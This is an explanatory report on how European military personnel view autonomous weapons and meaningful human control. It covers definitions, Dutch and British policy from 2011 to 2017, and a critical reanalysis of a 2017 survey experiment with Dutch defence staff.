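# What European military personnel think about autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

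## What weapon autonomy and human control mean

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. European governments are investing in autonomous functions for their armed forces and also say that people must keep control over the use of force. Diplomats and lawyers usually call this requirement meaningful human control, which means that people must understand an attack well enough, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for it. Members of the armed forces would exercise that control, such as the commander who sends a weapon out, the operator at the console and the military lawyer who advises them. Since 2017 researchers have surveyed or interviewed some of these people, mainly in the Netherlands and Estonia, and British officers have given evidence to Parliament. Their answers depend a good deal on what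 they and their questioners understood by autonomy and control.

### Autonomous weapons

The definition above is close to the one used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict and wants new binding rules on these weapons. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words. No definition is binding on everyone, and Tom Watts thought universal agreement unlikely in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee in 2023, because each party to the debate prefers a definition that suits its interests.

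A person switches on an autonomous weapon. Its sensors then measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and the weapon fires when the readings match a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, defines this profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The user therefore chooses a kind of target but does not know which particular object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

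Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It also includes ships' close-in guns, systems that protect armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming projectiles, and some loitering munitions, which are small expendable aircraft that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked, and software that only advises people whom or what to attack. Apart from mines, armed forces today mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under the watch of an operator who can intervene. Officers who tell researchers that autonomous weapons are unacceptable may not be thinking of the guns that already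 protect their own navy's ships.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the sequence of decisions that ends in an attack. A person in the loop approves each attack, a person on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop an attack, and a person out of the loop has no part in the attack once the weapon is activated.

The same weapon can put its operator in, on or out of the loop, depending on its setting and what the crew does. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles that get past the fleet's other weapons. British ships carry it too. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact file, Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a threat by itself and then assess whether it has destroyed it, firing 4,500 rounds a minute. In manual mode, the computer identifies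 a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator fires, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer also does the firing, while the operator watches and can break off the engagement, which puts the operator on the loop. If nobody were watching, the same mode would leave people out of the loop.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s, searches for enemy radars and attacks them. The political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, cites it as a weapon that can use its sensor data to strike without human intervention, so the people who launch it are out of the loop. But the Switchblade 300, an American loitering munition, needs an operator's approval for each strike, according to its manufacturer, and the operator can call off the attack if, say, a civilian walks into view.

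Outsiders often cannot tell which mode a crew has used. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had programmed Turkish Kargu-2 munitions to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator performs every mission, but Bode points out that the company's earlier advertising had described an autonomous mode.

Bode's larger complaint is that a person can be in or on the loop and still control very little. Operators of air defence systems may have nothing useful to do for long stretches, then have only a couple of seconds to judge a target that the computer has chosen by a process they do not fully understand. Bode finds that such difficulties contributed to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two cases of friendly fire during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These cases were selected because they were failures,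 so they cannot be used to estimate how often supervision works. They do show that a survey question about "a human in the loop" leaves out how much control that person has.

### Where control can sit

People who agree that humans must control weapons may still disagree about when humans must exercise that control. One answer is strike approval, in which a person authorises each attack. The other is the deployment decision, in which a person decides to launch a weapon with set targets, area and duration, and the weapon may then strike without further approval.

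Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting control over individual attacks at the centre of the debate. Having a person approve each strike is the most direct way to meet that demand, although the campaign group does not count it as control if the person only presses a button when a computer prompts them, without real awareness. The military objection is that approval sacrifices speed. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* grants that an operator who authorises each attack has meaningful control, but argues that speed is the reason armed forces would want an autonomous weapon in the first place.

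*NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) gives the fullest argument for locating human control in the decision to deploy. For Roorda, the moment that matters is the last one at which anyone can influence the violence. With a sniper, that is the pull of the trigger. With a cruise missile that its operators can reprogramme in flight, it comes some time after launch, and with a platform that hunts for tanks by itself, it is the launch. Whoever decides at that point has to know the situation, how the weapon will behave, how things may change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If doubt remains, the commander can shrink the area, shorten the mission, restrict the weapon to targets that look nothing like nearby civilian objects, or cancel the attack.

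In 2015, Dutch policy similarly included the human decision to deploy in its definition of an autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call this the Dutch or "wider loop" approach and reject it as too permissive. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* likewise insists that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. The ICRC calls for human involvement both before and during use. It reasons that, because nobody chooses the individual targets after activation, the user must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, and that this is possible only under tight limits on targets, area, duration and the number of strikes. It also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off, as far as feasible.

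The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a flying weapon carries the profile of one type of enemy tank and has no radio link once it is in the air. A commander sends it over ten square kilometres of desert for one hour, after reconnaissance has found tanks there and no civilians. This passes the deployment test but fails the strike-approval test, because nobody authorises any particular attack. Suppose instead that the weapon has a video link and an approval button, and another commander sends it over a town for six hours without checking what else there might match the profile. An operator approves each strike with only a few seconds to decide and a poor picture. This passes the strike-approval test, at least on paper, but fails the deployment test.

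Something like the second half of this case already happens with crewed aircraft, though with far better preparation. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Merel Ekelhof follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. The coordinates are loaded into the aircraft's computer, which suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch, probably without seeing the target. Other people gathered the intelligence and analysed the law hours or days before. Ekelhof concludes that control in a modern air force is spread over many people, and that a debate about one operator and one weapon leaves most of them out.

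### The targeting cycle

Most of those people work in the targeting cycle, the procedure that starts with a commander's aims and ends with a review of the attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* divides the cycle into six phases.

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance, within categories of target that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political governing body, has approved.
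2. Intelligence staff and targeting specialists study the enemy and propose targets. A board that includes legal advisers confirms that each target serves the objectives and that attacking it would be lawful. Protected sites go on a no-strike list.
3. Staff work out which means, violent or not, could produce the desired effect, and estimate the damage to civilians and their property. An autonomous weapon would come up here as one option among others.
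4. The commander approves a ranked list of targets and assigns forces to them, or drops an attack whose side effects nobody can reduce far enough.
5. The assigned unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out. In the air this means finding the target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, checking the remaining legal and safety questions, engaging it, and assessing the hit.
6. Staff assess the results, including civilian casualties, and recommend whether to attack again.

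NATO calls it deliberate targeting when staff know of a target well in advance and have time to take it through all of these steps. In dynamic targeting, the target turns up during operations and staff have much less time for the same checks. The procedure does not cover close combat or self-defence. Firing a ship's gun at an incoming missile would normally count as self-defence, so the human judgement in using Phalanx lies mostly in the captain's decision to allow automatic mode.

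Strike approval takes place in the fifth phase, just before the engagement. The deployment decision draws on everything before it, so Roorda argues that people stay in control of a weapon that selects which tanks to attack. Bode cautions that armed forces are also bringing AI into the earlier phases to sift data and suggest targets, and that staff officers under time pressure may trust a computer's output as readily as operators do.

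### The law and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. The principle of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. They may not target civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires an Article 36 review, in which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some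 or all circumstances.

Roorda thinks the weapon itself need not be able to tell a soldier from a civilian. The law requires a lawful result, and a crude weapon can produce one in a place where there is nothing but tanks. The ICRC also assigns the legal judgement to people and not machines, but it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This is because a soldier can surrender or fall wounded within seconds, long after the user has made that judgement, and a target profile is unlikely to capture all the ways this happens.

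Governments debate these matters in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose protocols restrict or ban arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which works on possible rules. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), European governments agree on the need for human control but differ on how to word it and how strictly to define it.

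### Kinds of evidence about military opinion

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of one scenario. Half might read about a drone whose operator approves the strike, and the other half about a drone that selects the target itself. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers suggests that the drone's autonomy caused it. This is good evidence of what changes participants' opinions, but it gives a reliable figure for a whole army only if the participants resemble the rest of that army. Respondents who approve of a drone in a survey also may not trust one in the field.

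Interviews are better at revealing people's reasons and what they mean by their words. Ekelhof's research drew on interviews and group conversations with more than fifty practitioners, and the ICRC post relies on interviews for much of its account of what aircrew do in the cockpit, a subject on which little had been published. Such material is not a sound basis for percentages, because the people who agree to talk, or whom a ministry puts forward, may differ from those who do not.

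Testimony to a parliamentary committee is public and attached to a name, so others can check and challenge it. But the committee picks the questions and the witnesses, and a serving officer will usually present the ministry's policy, while a retired one can speak more freely but may be out of date. Much of the written evidence comes from people who have never served. Watts, for instance, wrote to the Lords as an academic, and the submission is useful on weapons and definitions but doesn't show what military personnel think.

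## Dutch and British policy before personnel were surveyed, 2011–2017

By 2017, when researchers began to survey Dutch defence staff, the Dutch and British governments had policies on autonomous weapons. Both promised that humans would stay in control and ruled out what they called fully autonomous weapons, but they defined "autonomous" differently. Dutch policy counted a few existing weapons as autonomous and set conditions for their use, while the British Ministry of Defence used the word only for machines that had not yet been built.

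### Britain's doctrine note of 2011

The British definition came first, in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a note on drones from the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre. The note distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors by following preset rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system understands "higher level intent and direction", perceives its surroundings and chooses a course of action to achieve the result its commander wants. It does not depend on human oversight, though a human may still be watching.

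An autonomous system also had to be, in effect, "self-aware" and to understand a situation as well as a person does. No drone in service or in development met that standard, and even a very complex machine still counted as automated as long as it followed a set of rules.

The ministry had several reasons for this. Companies and academics were using the two words interchangeably, sometimes for the same aircraft. Since no definition would satisfy everyone, the ministry wanted simple ones that brought out the essential difference. It thought the difference mattered because autonomous drones would raise legal and moral questions of their own. It was also thinking of public opinion, and the note recommends using "remotely piloted aircraft" with the media because people who hear "unmanned" may wonder how much control anyone has over the weapons. Peace News' *Arms and the man*, an early critique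 of the note, called the definition "maximalist" and objected that scientists were using a substantially different one.

Under the British definition, the Phalanx gun was "fully automated", and so was C-RAM, which shot down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases in Afghanistan. The UK Ministry of Defence considered both lawful because a human could not react in time, and because the damage from incoming fire would justify any harm the automatic mode might do. But a later passage on ethics in the same document lists C-RAM as an example of "autonomous weapon systems". If specialists could mix up the two terms within one document, service personnel answering a survey could easily do so too.

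The note also contains an early version of the British pledge. The ministry said it "currently has no intention" of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons, though it wanted more automation where that would make systems more effective. Once a drone could find a target and request permission to attack, the note said, letting it fire by itself would be "only a small technical step". Its objections to taking that step were mostly practical. The step would be legal if the system could properly weigh military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, but the note said this would be extremely hard and expensive to prove, especially in crowded cities and coastal waters. It was less certain about the ethics. It warned that a robot does not understand why it is attacking and processes a school bus and a tank alike as data, but added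 that a robot cannot commit a massacre out of anger. It urged the government to decide quickly what machine behaviour it would accept.

The ministry held that legal responsibility stays with the last person to order a particular action. This assumes that the system keeps behaving predictably after the order, but the ministry expected predictability to fall as missions and surroundings became more complex. On a long mission in a complicated setting, the responsible person would therefore have to supervise throughout, using a two-way data link that could be intermittent.

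The Chiefs of Staff directed the note's publication, and its writers consulted drone operators, the warfare centres, the central staff and the Military Aviation Authority. They recorded "broad agreement" among contributors but not a consensus, and they did not say what the operators had told them. Ian Shields, a retired group captain, wrote in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, his review for a Royal Air Force journal, that such notes go through less rigorous staffing than formal doctrine and may serve simply to give later debate a starting point.

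### The Dutch advisory report of 2015

In 2013 the Dutch government told parliament that its forces were not developing autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so. In April 2015 the ministers of foreign affairs and defence asked two standing advisory bodies what role such weapons might play, how accountability might change, and what "meaningful human control" could contribute. They were the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and a committee on public international law known as the CAVV, and they replied that October in a joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015).

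A retired lieutenant-general, Marcel Urlings, chaired the joint committee, and a retired major-general, Cees Homan, advised it. The other members were academics, most of them lawyers. The only serving officer on record is a major who liaised for the defence ministry. The committee consulted an ethicist, two scientists and a campaigner from the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Merel Ekelhof, whose work on pilots and targeting appears above, attended as an observer. The report therefore drew on senior military experience, but it is not evidence of what serving commanders or operators thought.

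The advisers defined an autonomous weapon by four features:

- The weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.
- The targets match criteria that people have set in advance.
- A human has decided to deploy the weapon.
- Nobody can stop the attack once it is under way.

The last feature makes the definition unusually narrow. The advisers believed that their wording reflected the ICRC's and the US Department of Defense's definitions, but neither of those requires that the attack be unstoppable. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper, a close-in gun much like Phalanx, can select and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The Advisory Council on International Affairs did not count Goalkeeper or the Patriot air defence missile as autonomous weapons, because an operator can switch them off. The advisers did count the Harpy, and wrote that Brimstone, an air-launched anti-tank missile, shared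 most of the same characteristics.

The advisers used a separate term, "fully autonomous", for a weapon that would follow rules it had learned or made for itself and attack targets no human had anticipated. In its purest form, such a weapon would run the whole targeting cycle, from setting the military objective to choosing the time and place of attack. They thought such a weapon was unlikely to appear for several decades and could not see why any state would want it.

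#### Control before launch

The distinction depends on separating the narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and attacks a particular target, from the wider loop, which is the whole targeting cycle. An autonomous weapon takes humans out of the narrow loop only. In the advisers' view, the weapon makes no real decisions, because it carries out rules that humans have written. Like Roorda, whose paper they cite, they thought the real decision to use force is made when the weapon is deployed.

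For this decision to count as meaningful human control, the Advisory Council on International Affairs required at least three things, which it took from the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to be sure that the attack will be lawful.
3. Designers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and its users have proper training.

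The advisers also held that merely pressing a button was not enough, but they rejected a much stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics. Under that standard, a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to call off the attack quickly. The advisers pointed out that people have fought without a live view of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that being able to abort an attack in flight is a recent luxury.

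This could still be demanding in practice. For example, a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape might hit a school bus in a populated area, so the commander would have to know how often it makes such mistakes and what traffic to expect, or else not use it. The advisers expected that for at least ten years no weapon would be able to judge proportionality by itself in most situations, and that commanders could use autonomous weapons responsibly in only a limited number of cases, such as at sea or in thinly populated areas. They were picturing wars fought largely among civilians, against opponents who do not wear uniforms. A large conventional war in Europe would offer more of the targets they thought suitable.

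#### Accountability without a gap

Critics such as Human Rights Watch had argued that if a weapon picks its own targets, nobody can be held responsible for its mistakes. The Advisory Council on International Affairs replied that responsibility shifts to the commander who deploys the weapon and, potentially, to the soldier who activates it. A commander who knowingly accepts a substantial risk of war crimes is reckless and can be prosecuted under Dutch law. Using the weapon in a situation it was not built for, or giving it to poorly trained operators, could count as reckless. The delay between activation and attack would be no excuse, and the advisers thought it was a reason for more caution.

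They admitted that most legal scholars think recklessness is not enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court, which would leave a gap there, although national courts could fill it. They also admitted that the usual rule that commanders answer for crimes they fail to prevent or punish applies only to human subordinates, because a commander cannot punish a machine.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a careful commander properly uses a tested weapon and it kills civilians because of a fault nobody could have foreseen. The advisers answered that this does not differ fundamentally from the failure of any other weapon, though complexity makes failures more likely. They added that the state may be liable if it neglected testing or training. This is a fair reply to the claim that autonomy creates an entirely new problem, but it does not show that there will always be a person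 who can fairly be blamed.

#### The government's response

The advisers concluded that autonomous weapons would have a role in the Dutch armed forces, always under meaningful human control. They advised against a moratorium, which they considered unnecessary and unworkable, and recommended strict Article 36 reviews and ethics training for commanders. The two ministers replied on 4 March 2016 in a letter to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (*Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2016). According to a later government summary in the Tweede Kamer's papers, the ministers' position was that humans must always be in the wider loop, and Dutch policy still rested largely on the 2015 advice in mid-2021, shortly before the advisers updated it. The defence minister took the same position in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2021), writing that forces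 may use autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control and that fully autonomous weapons cannot comply with international law.

In *Killer robots* (2016), PAX complained that the ministers, in their reply, were satisfied with human influence over the programming, the choice of targets and the moment of activation. PAX wanted people to keep control over target selection and attack while the weapon was in use, and it wanted a ban on weapons that lack such control. PAX therefore wanted humans to approve strikes, while the Dutch government had clearly settled for human control over the decision to deploy the weapon.

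### Britain's pledge of 2017

In August 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence replaced its note with formal doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017). By then British Reaper drones had flown more than 70,000 hours over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and the ministry was more confident. It dismissed the fear of a "PlayStation generation" of operators who lose touch with the reality of what they do, and wrote that drone crews suffer the same psychological stresses as other aircrew.

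The wording that Watts quotes keeps the demanding requirement that a fully autonomous weapon system understand higher-level intent, and the ministry still classed Phalanx as "automated". The ministry warned that other countries and manufacturers used these words differently, and said its own definitions were "tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons" and to its interpretation of international law. A broader definition would therefore have changed what the government was promising.

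IBTimes UK's *Britain's military will ensure drones are always under human control* reported that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and that its weapons would always be under human control as "an absolute guarantee of human oversight, authority and accountability". The armed forces minister, Mark Lancaster, said this was because people must make such important decisions. General Sir Richard Barrons, a former defence chief, thought that lethal autonomous weapons were "bound to come" anyway, because other countries did not have the same struggle over values. He summed up the ministry's policy as always having "a man in the loop". Taken literally, this is stricter than British practice, since the operator of a Phalanx in automatic mode is only on the loop.

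Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* gave the ministry some credit for acknowledging that its definition differed from those of other states. Other critics were harsher. *Off the Leash* (Burt, 2018), a study for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, reported accusations of "sleight of hand", because the ministry could oppose autonomous weapons while working on systems that most governments would call autonomous weapons. It added that senior members of the British forces had endorsed autonomous weapons, and that since 2015 Britain had declined to support moves towards a ban at the Geneva talks. Watts agreed with critics that the definition set a standard machines might never meet, and that it was so far from other countries' definitions that it weakened Britain's influence in the debate.

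The ministry had a point, since its definition was public and a commander can plan around a machine that follows known rules much more easily than around one that interprets orders. But the critics were right about the pledge not to develop autonomous drones. It gave up very little because, by the ministry's own account in 2011, no drone then in development was autonomous. The promise to keep all weapons under human control covers far more, though it leaves open whether watching a weapon is enough or someone has to approve each strike. The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine, and in 2022 the government adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement".

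### One weapon under both definitions

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to circle over a set area for two hours. It carries the radio signature of one type of enemy air defence radar and dives on the first radar that matches. It has no link to an operator, so nobody can recall it.

This is an autonomous weapon by the Dutch definition. It picks the particular radar itself, using criteria that people set. A commander decided to launch it, and no one can stop the attack once it has begun. It is not fully autonomous, because people also chose the type of target, the area and the time. Dutch forces could therefore use it if the commander met the three requirements for meaningful human control.

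The same munition is automated under the British definition, because it compares a signal with a stored pattern and follows a rule, but does not understand the commander's intent. The UK Ministry of Defence would not have called it an unmanned aircraft in 2011, since the note excludes systems that are built mainly to deliver a warhead and are not designed to be recovered. The pledge not to develop fully autonomous weapons would not cover it. The 2011 wording is less clear, because the decision to launch may or may not count as human intervention in the chain of command.

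According to Watts, the British Army tested a loitering munition called Fire Shadow between 2008 and 2011 and planned to send it to Afghanistan in 2012, but dropped the plan because the weapon was unreliable. The Ministry of Defence eventually cancelled the project at a loss of £95 million. The 2017 pledge would not have prevented a version of Fire Shadow that found its own targets by matching them to a stored pattern.

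The table adds two other weapons and the American definition, which nearly matches the ICRC's.

| Weapon | Advisory Council on International Affairs | UK Ministry of Defence | US Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, with an operator who can stop it | Not autonomous | Automated | Autonomous |
| Loitering munition that nobody can recall | Autonomous | Automated | Autonomous |
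| Machine that receives a general order and works out for itself what to attack | Fully autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The Dutch and British definitions agree only on the weapon in the last row, which did not exist. If a 2017 survey had asked whether the armed forces should buy autonomous weapons, a Dutch officer who followed the 2015 report might have pictured the Harpy, while a British officer who followed the doctrine would have pictured a weapon that did not exist.

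## What Dutch defence staff said in surveys from 2017 onward

In June 2017, 239 people working for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military personnel, took part in a survey experiment on autonomous weapons. Major Ilse Verdiesen reported the results in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017), her master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Verdiesen, an officer in the Royal Netherlands Army, did the research during a five-month army posting to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. EuroISME, a society for military ethics, chose the work as its thesis of the year for 2018 and later published it as a book (Verdiesen, 2020).

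Campaigners spoke of a "fundamental moral line" that machines must not cross, but she found hardly any data on what soldiers or the public thought about it. Her experiment measured how people react to an autonomous strike that has gone wrong. In a smaller study published in 2022, she asked a group of experts how far an armed system should be allowed to go before anyone is hurt.

### One strike in three versions

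Every respondent read the same scenario. A military convoy is taking supplies to a camp near Mosul in Iraq, and the commander has ordered an armed drone to protect it. Three miles from the camp, the drone detects a vehicle behind a mountain range, coming towards the convoy at high speed. Four people are inside with large objects shaped like weapons, and the drone recognises the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road.

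Only a few words differed between versions. In the first, the drone was "human operated". In the second, it was "autonomous", with no further explanation. In the third, it was autonomous and described as deliberating between options, weighing the pros and cons and deciding to attack. Survey software assigned each person to one version at random.

Verdiesen cared most about the second version, since she wanted to see what ideas about autonomous weapons people already had. For the thesis, she adopted the Dutch advisers' 2015 definition, under which nobody can stop the attack once it is under way. But the story leaves out whether anyone could have called this drone off, so one respondent might have pictured an operator watching the screen, ready to abort, and another an empty control room. The human-operated version is almost as vague, because the operator never appears in it and the "human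 operated drone" does the detecting, identifying and attacking.

She had first tested different stories, some without civilian deaths, in pilots with about 1,200 paid online workers, most of them in the United States. For the Dutch survey, she expected enough answers for only three versions, and she kept the ending in which civilians died because it had produced the clearest differences in the pilots. Dutch defence staff therefore never judged an autonomous strike that went well. This omission matters because people in the second pilot had more confidence in either kind of drone after a strike that harmed no civilians.

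### The tool hypothesis

Verdiesen expected soldiers to see an autonomous weapon as a tool, like any other weapon. If so, they should not attribute thoughts or goals to it. Psychologists call the capacity to plan and act "agency", and earlier experiments had found that people attribute it to computers and robots. She registered two predictions in advance, that respondents would see no more agency in the plain autonomous drone than in the human-operated one, and that they would see clearly less in it than in the drone that weighs its options.

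To measure agency, she asked respondents how far they agreed with four statements, on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Thought: the drone thinks independently about how to deal with the vehicle, and deliberates between options.
- Goal setting: it decides independently whether eliminating the vehicle should be its goal.
- Acting freely: it has several options and decides independently whether it needs to eliminate the vehicle.
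- Achieving goals: it decides independently whether to launch a plan, which means selecting the vehicle, calibrating its weapons and attacking.

She had dropped a fifth statement, about consulting moral rules, after the first pilot. Each person's agency score was the average of the four answers. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was .865, and researchers usually want at least .7.

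Contrary to the first prediction, respondents saw more agency in the plain autonomous drone than in the human-operated one, with a p-value of .001. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one such experiment in a thousand. The second prediction was not supported either. The drone that weighs its options scored slightly higher than the plain autonomous drone, but the p-value was .063, just above the usual threshold of .05. Verdiesen rejected her hypothesis and concluded that people see autonomous weapons as "more than just a tool to achieve an effect".

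That conclusion goes too far. All four statements contain the word "independently", and independence from an operator is what distinguishes an autonomous drone from a human-operated one. Someone who thinks the autonomous drone is a complicated machine with no mind could still agree that it decides independently whether to select the vehicle and attack, because that is what happens in the story. The same person would disagree about the human-operated drone, because its operator decides. So the gap may only show that people understood what they read. The problem is worse in the third version, which uses nearly the same words about deliberating between options as the first statement on the scale.

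The four questions could have this high an alpha even if they all measured only whether people know what "autonomous" means. A better test would include questions whose answers don't follow from the story, such as whether the drone wanted to protect the convoy or understood that the children would die.

The answers about blame fit the tool hypothesis rather well. Respondents also rated whether the drone was to blame for what happened. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019), which uses the same survey, reports average ratings of 23 out of 100 for the human-operated drone and 15 and 18 for the two autonomous ones. If people really believed that the autonomous drone had freely chosen to attack after thinking it over, one would expect them to blame it more than this, and certainly more than the human-operated one. One respondent called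 a drone "a mere instrument" in a written comment.

The hypothesis was also about military personnel, but Verdiesen tested it on 149 military respondents combined with 90 civilian employees of the ministry, because she considered 149 too few for a robust analysis. Soldiers and civilians gave similar agency scores for the first two versions, so combining them probably did little to distort the main comparison. But soldiers saw much more agency than civilians did in the drone that weighs its options. Verdiesen was not sure why. She suggested that the civilians included more people who had worked with AI, and that soldiers may have taken the text more literally. If the second explanation is right, soldiers agreed that the drone deliberates because they had just read that it does.

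### Trust, dignity and worry

Verdiesen also asked about trust, confidence, support, human dignity, anxiety, fairness, expectations and harm, again on a scale from 0 to 100. The 2019 article gives averages for three of these and for blame.

| Statement | Human-operated drone | Autonomous drone | Autonomous drone that weighs its options |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can trust the drone to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 | 30 |
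| The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67 | 72 |

Respondents also had significantly more confidence in the human-operated drone and were more willing to support the military's use of it. Their views of the two drones did not differ significantly on whether the drone's actions were fair, matched their expectations or caused harm.

Respondents also rated the human-operated drone poorly. Its average score for trust was below the midpoint and its average for dignity was lower still, which is unsurprising after a strike that killed five children. The autonomous drone scored another 11 points lower on trust and at least 14 points higher on worry. These are real differences, but much of the unhappiness was already present with the human-operated drone.

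Whether the autonomous drone weighed its options made no significant difference on any of these measures. People seem to have reacted more to the absence of an operator, or simply to the word "autonomous", than to how the drone chose its target.

The statements about trust and confidence are both about whether the drone will take the correct actions in future. They measure nearly the same thing, so their results are less independent than they look. Verdiesen treated this whole part of the survey as exploratory. She had registered a prediction about agency but none about trust, dignity or support, so these results need a second study more than the agency result does.

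The wording causes other problems. She asked about the drone rather than its operator so that she could compare the two machines. But whether the human-operated drone acts correctly next time depends on its operator, and respondents may well have answered with the operator in mind. She also asked whether the drone had acted as respondents expected, but in her conclusions she presents their answers as expectations about what drones will do in the future.

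The Dutch survey included no questions about the commander's blame or responsibility for the harm, although the pilots had. In the first pilot, people seemed to shift responsibility for the harm from the drone to the commander when the drone had little agency. The second pilot did not repeat the result, and Verdiesen dropped the questions. Respondents who gave the drone low blame scores may have blamed the commander, the operator, the manufacturer, the insurgents or nobody, so the survey cannot show whether Dutch defence staff saw an accountability gap.

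Defence staff thought that autonomous drones showed less respect for human dignity, an objection that campaigners often raise, but she warned that this does not mean that military personnel disapprove of autonomous weapons or share the campaigners' reasons. Respondents also liked the autonomous drone less than the human-operated one after a disastrous strike, but this does not show whether they wanted to buy it, restrict it or ban it.

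### Recruitment and drop-out

Verdiesen emailed an anonymous link to about 40 military colleagues, who forwarded it to others, and she put a notice on the army's internal website. The survey was open for 16 days. This was a sensible approach because neither her university hosts nor the ministry allowed her to collect email or IP addresses. The respondents were people who knew her, knew someone who did, or were interested enough to click on the notice. Army staff were probably overrepresented compared with navy and air force staff, and about 95 per cent of respondents were men. Verdiesen wrote that the sample does not represent the ministry, so the averages can't be taken as the opinion of the Dutch armed forces.

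Because the survey was anonymous, she also could not tell whether someone had answered twice, perhaps after seeing a different version of the story, or whether colleagues had discussed it first. An outsider with the link could have taken part.

Although the sample does not represent the ministry, the comparison between the three drones could still be fair if chance alone decided who read which version, but there is reason to doubt that it did. Of the 327 people who responded, 239 completed the survey and passed an attention check, which asked them to set one of the sliders to 40. Among these 239, 64 had read about the human-operated drone, 96 about the plain autonomous drone and 79 about the one that weighs its options. If each person had an equal chance of getting each version, groups at least this uneven would come up only about one time in 25, and the researcher had set the software to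 keep the groups even.

She suggested that the software may have failed to divide people evenly, in which case the comparison could still be sound. Alternatively, people who had come for a survey on autonomous weapons may have lost interest and left when they read about an ordinary drone. If the software had divided all 327 people evenly, 109 would have read each version, so the human-operated group would have lost 45 people and the plain autonomous group only 13.

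Drop-out like this is called selective attrition, and it can produce a difference where none exists. If the people who left the human-operated group were mainly those who distrust all armed drones and had wanted to say so about autonomous ones, those who stayed would be more trusting than the people in the other two groups. Some of the 11-point gap in trust would then come from the drop-out. If enthusiasts for new technology left instead, the true gap might be larger than 11 points. Verdiesen had asked the survey company to check its software, and the thesis leaves the question open.

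### The result on fairness

Before the survey, Verdiesen thought that defence staff might find the human-operated strike fairer. The difference was not significant, and she concluded that they consider the two kinds of drone "equally fair". This does not follow, because a non-significant result can also occur when a survey is too small to detect a real difference.

The survey was rather small. It was designed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, which is a gap between two groups equal to four-tenths of the typical spread in people's answers. That takes about 98 people in each group. The groups had 64 and 96 people, which reduced the chance to about 70 per cent. For a gap half as large, the chance was about 25 per cent.

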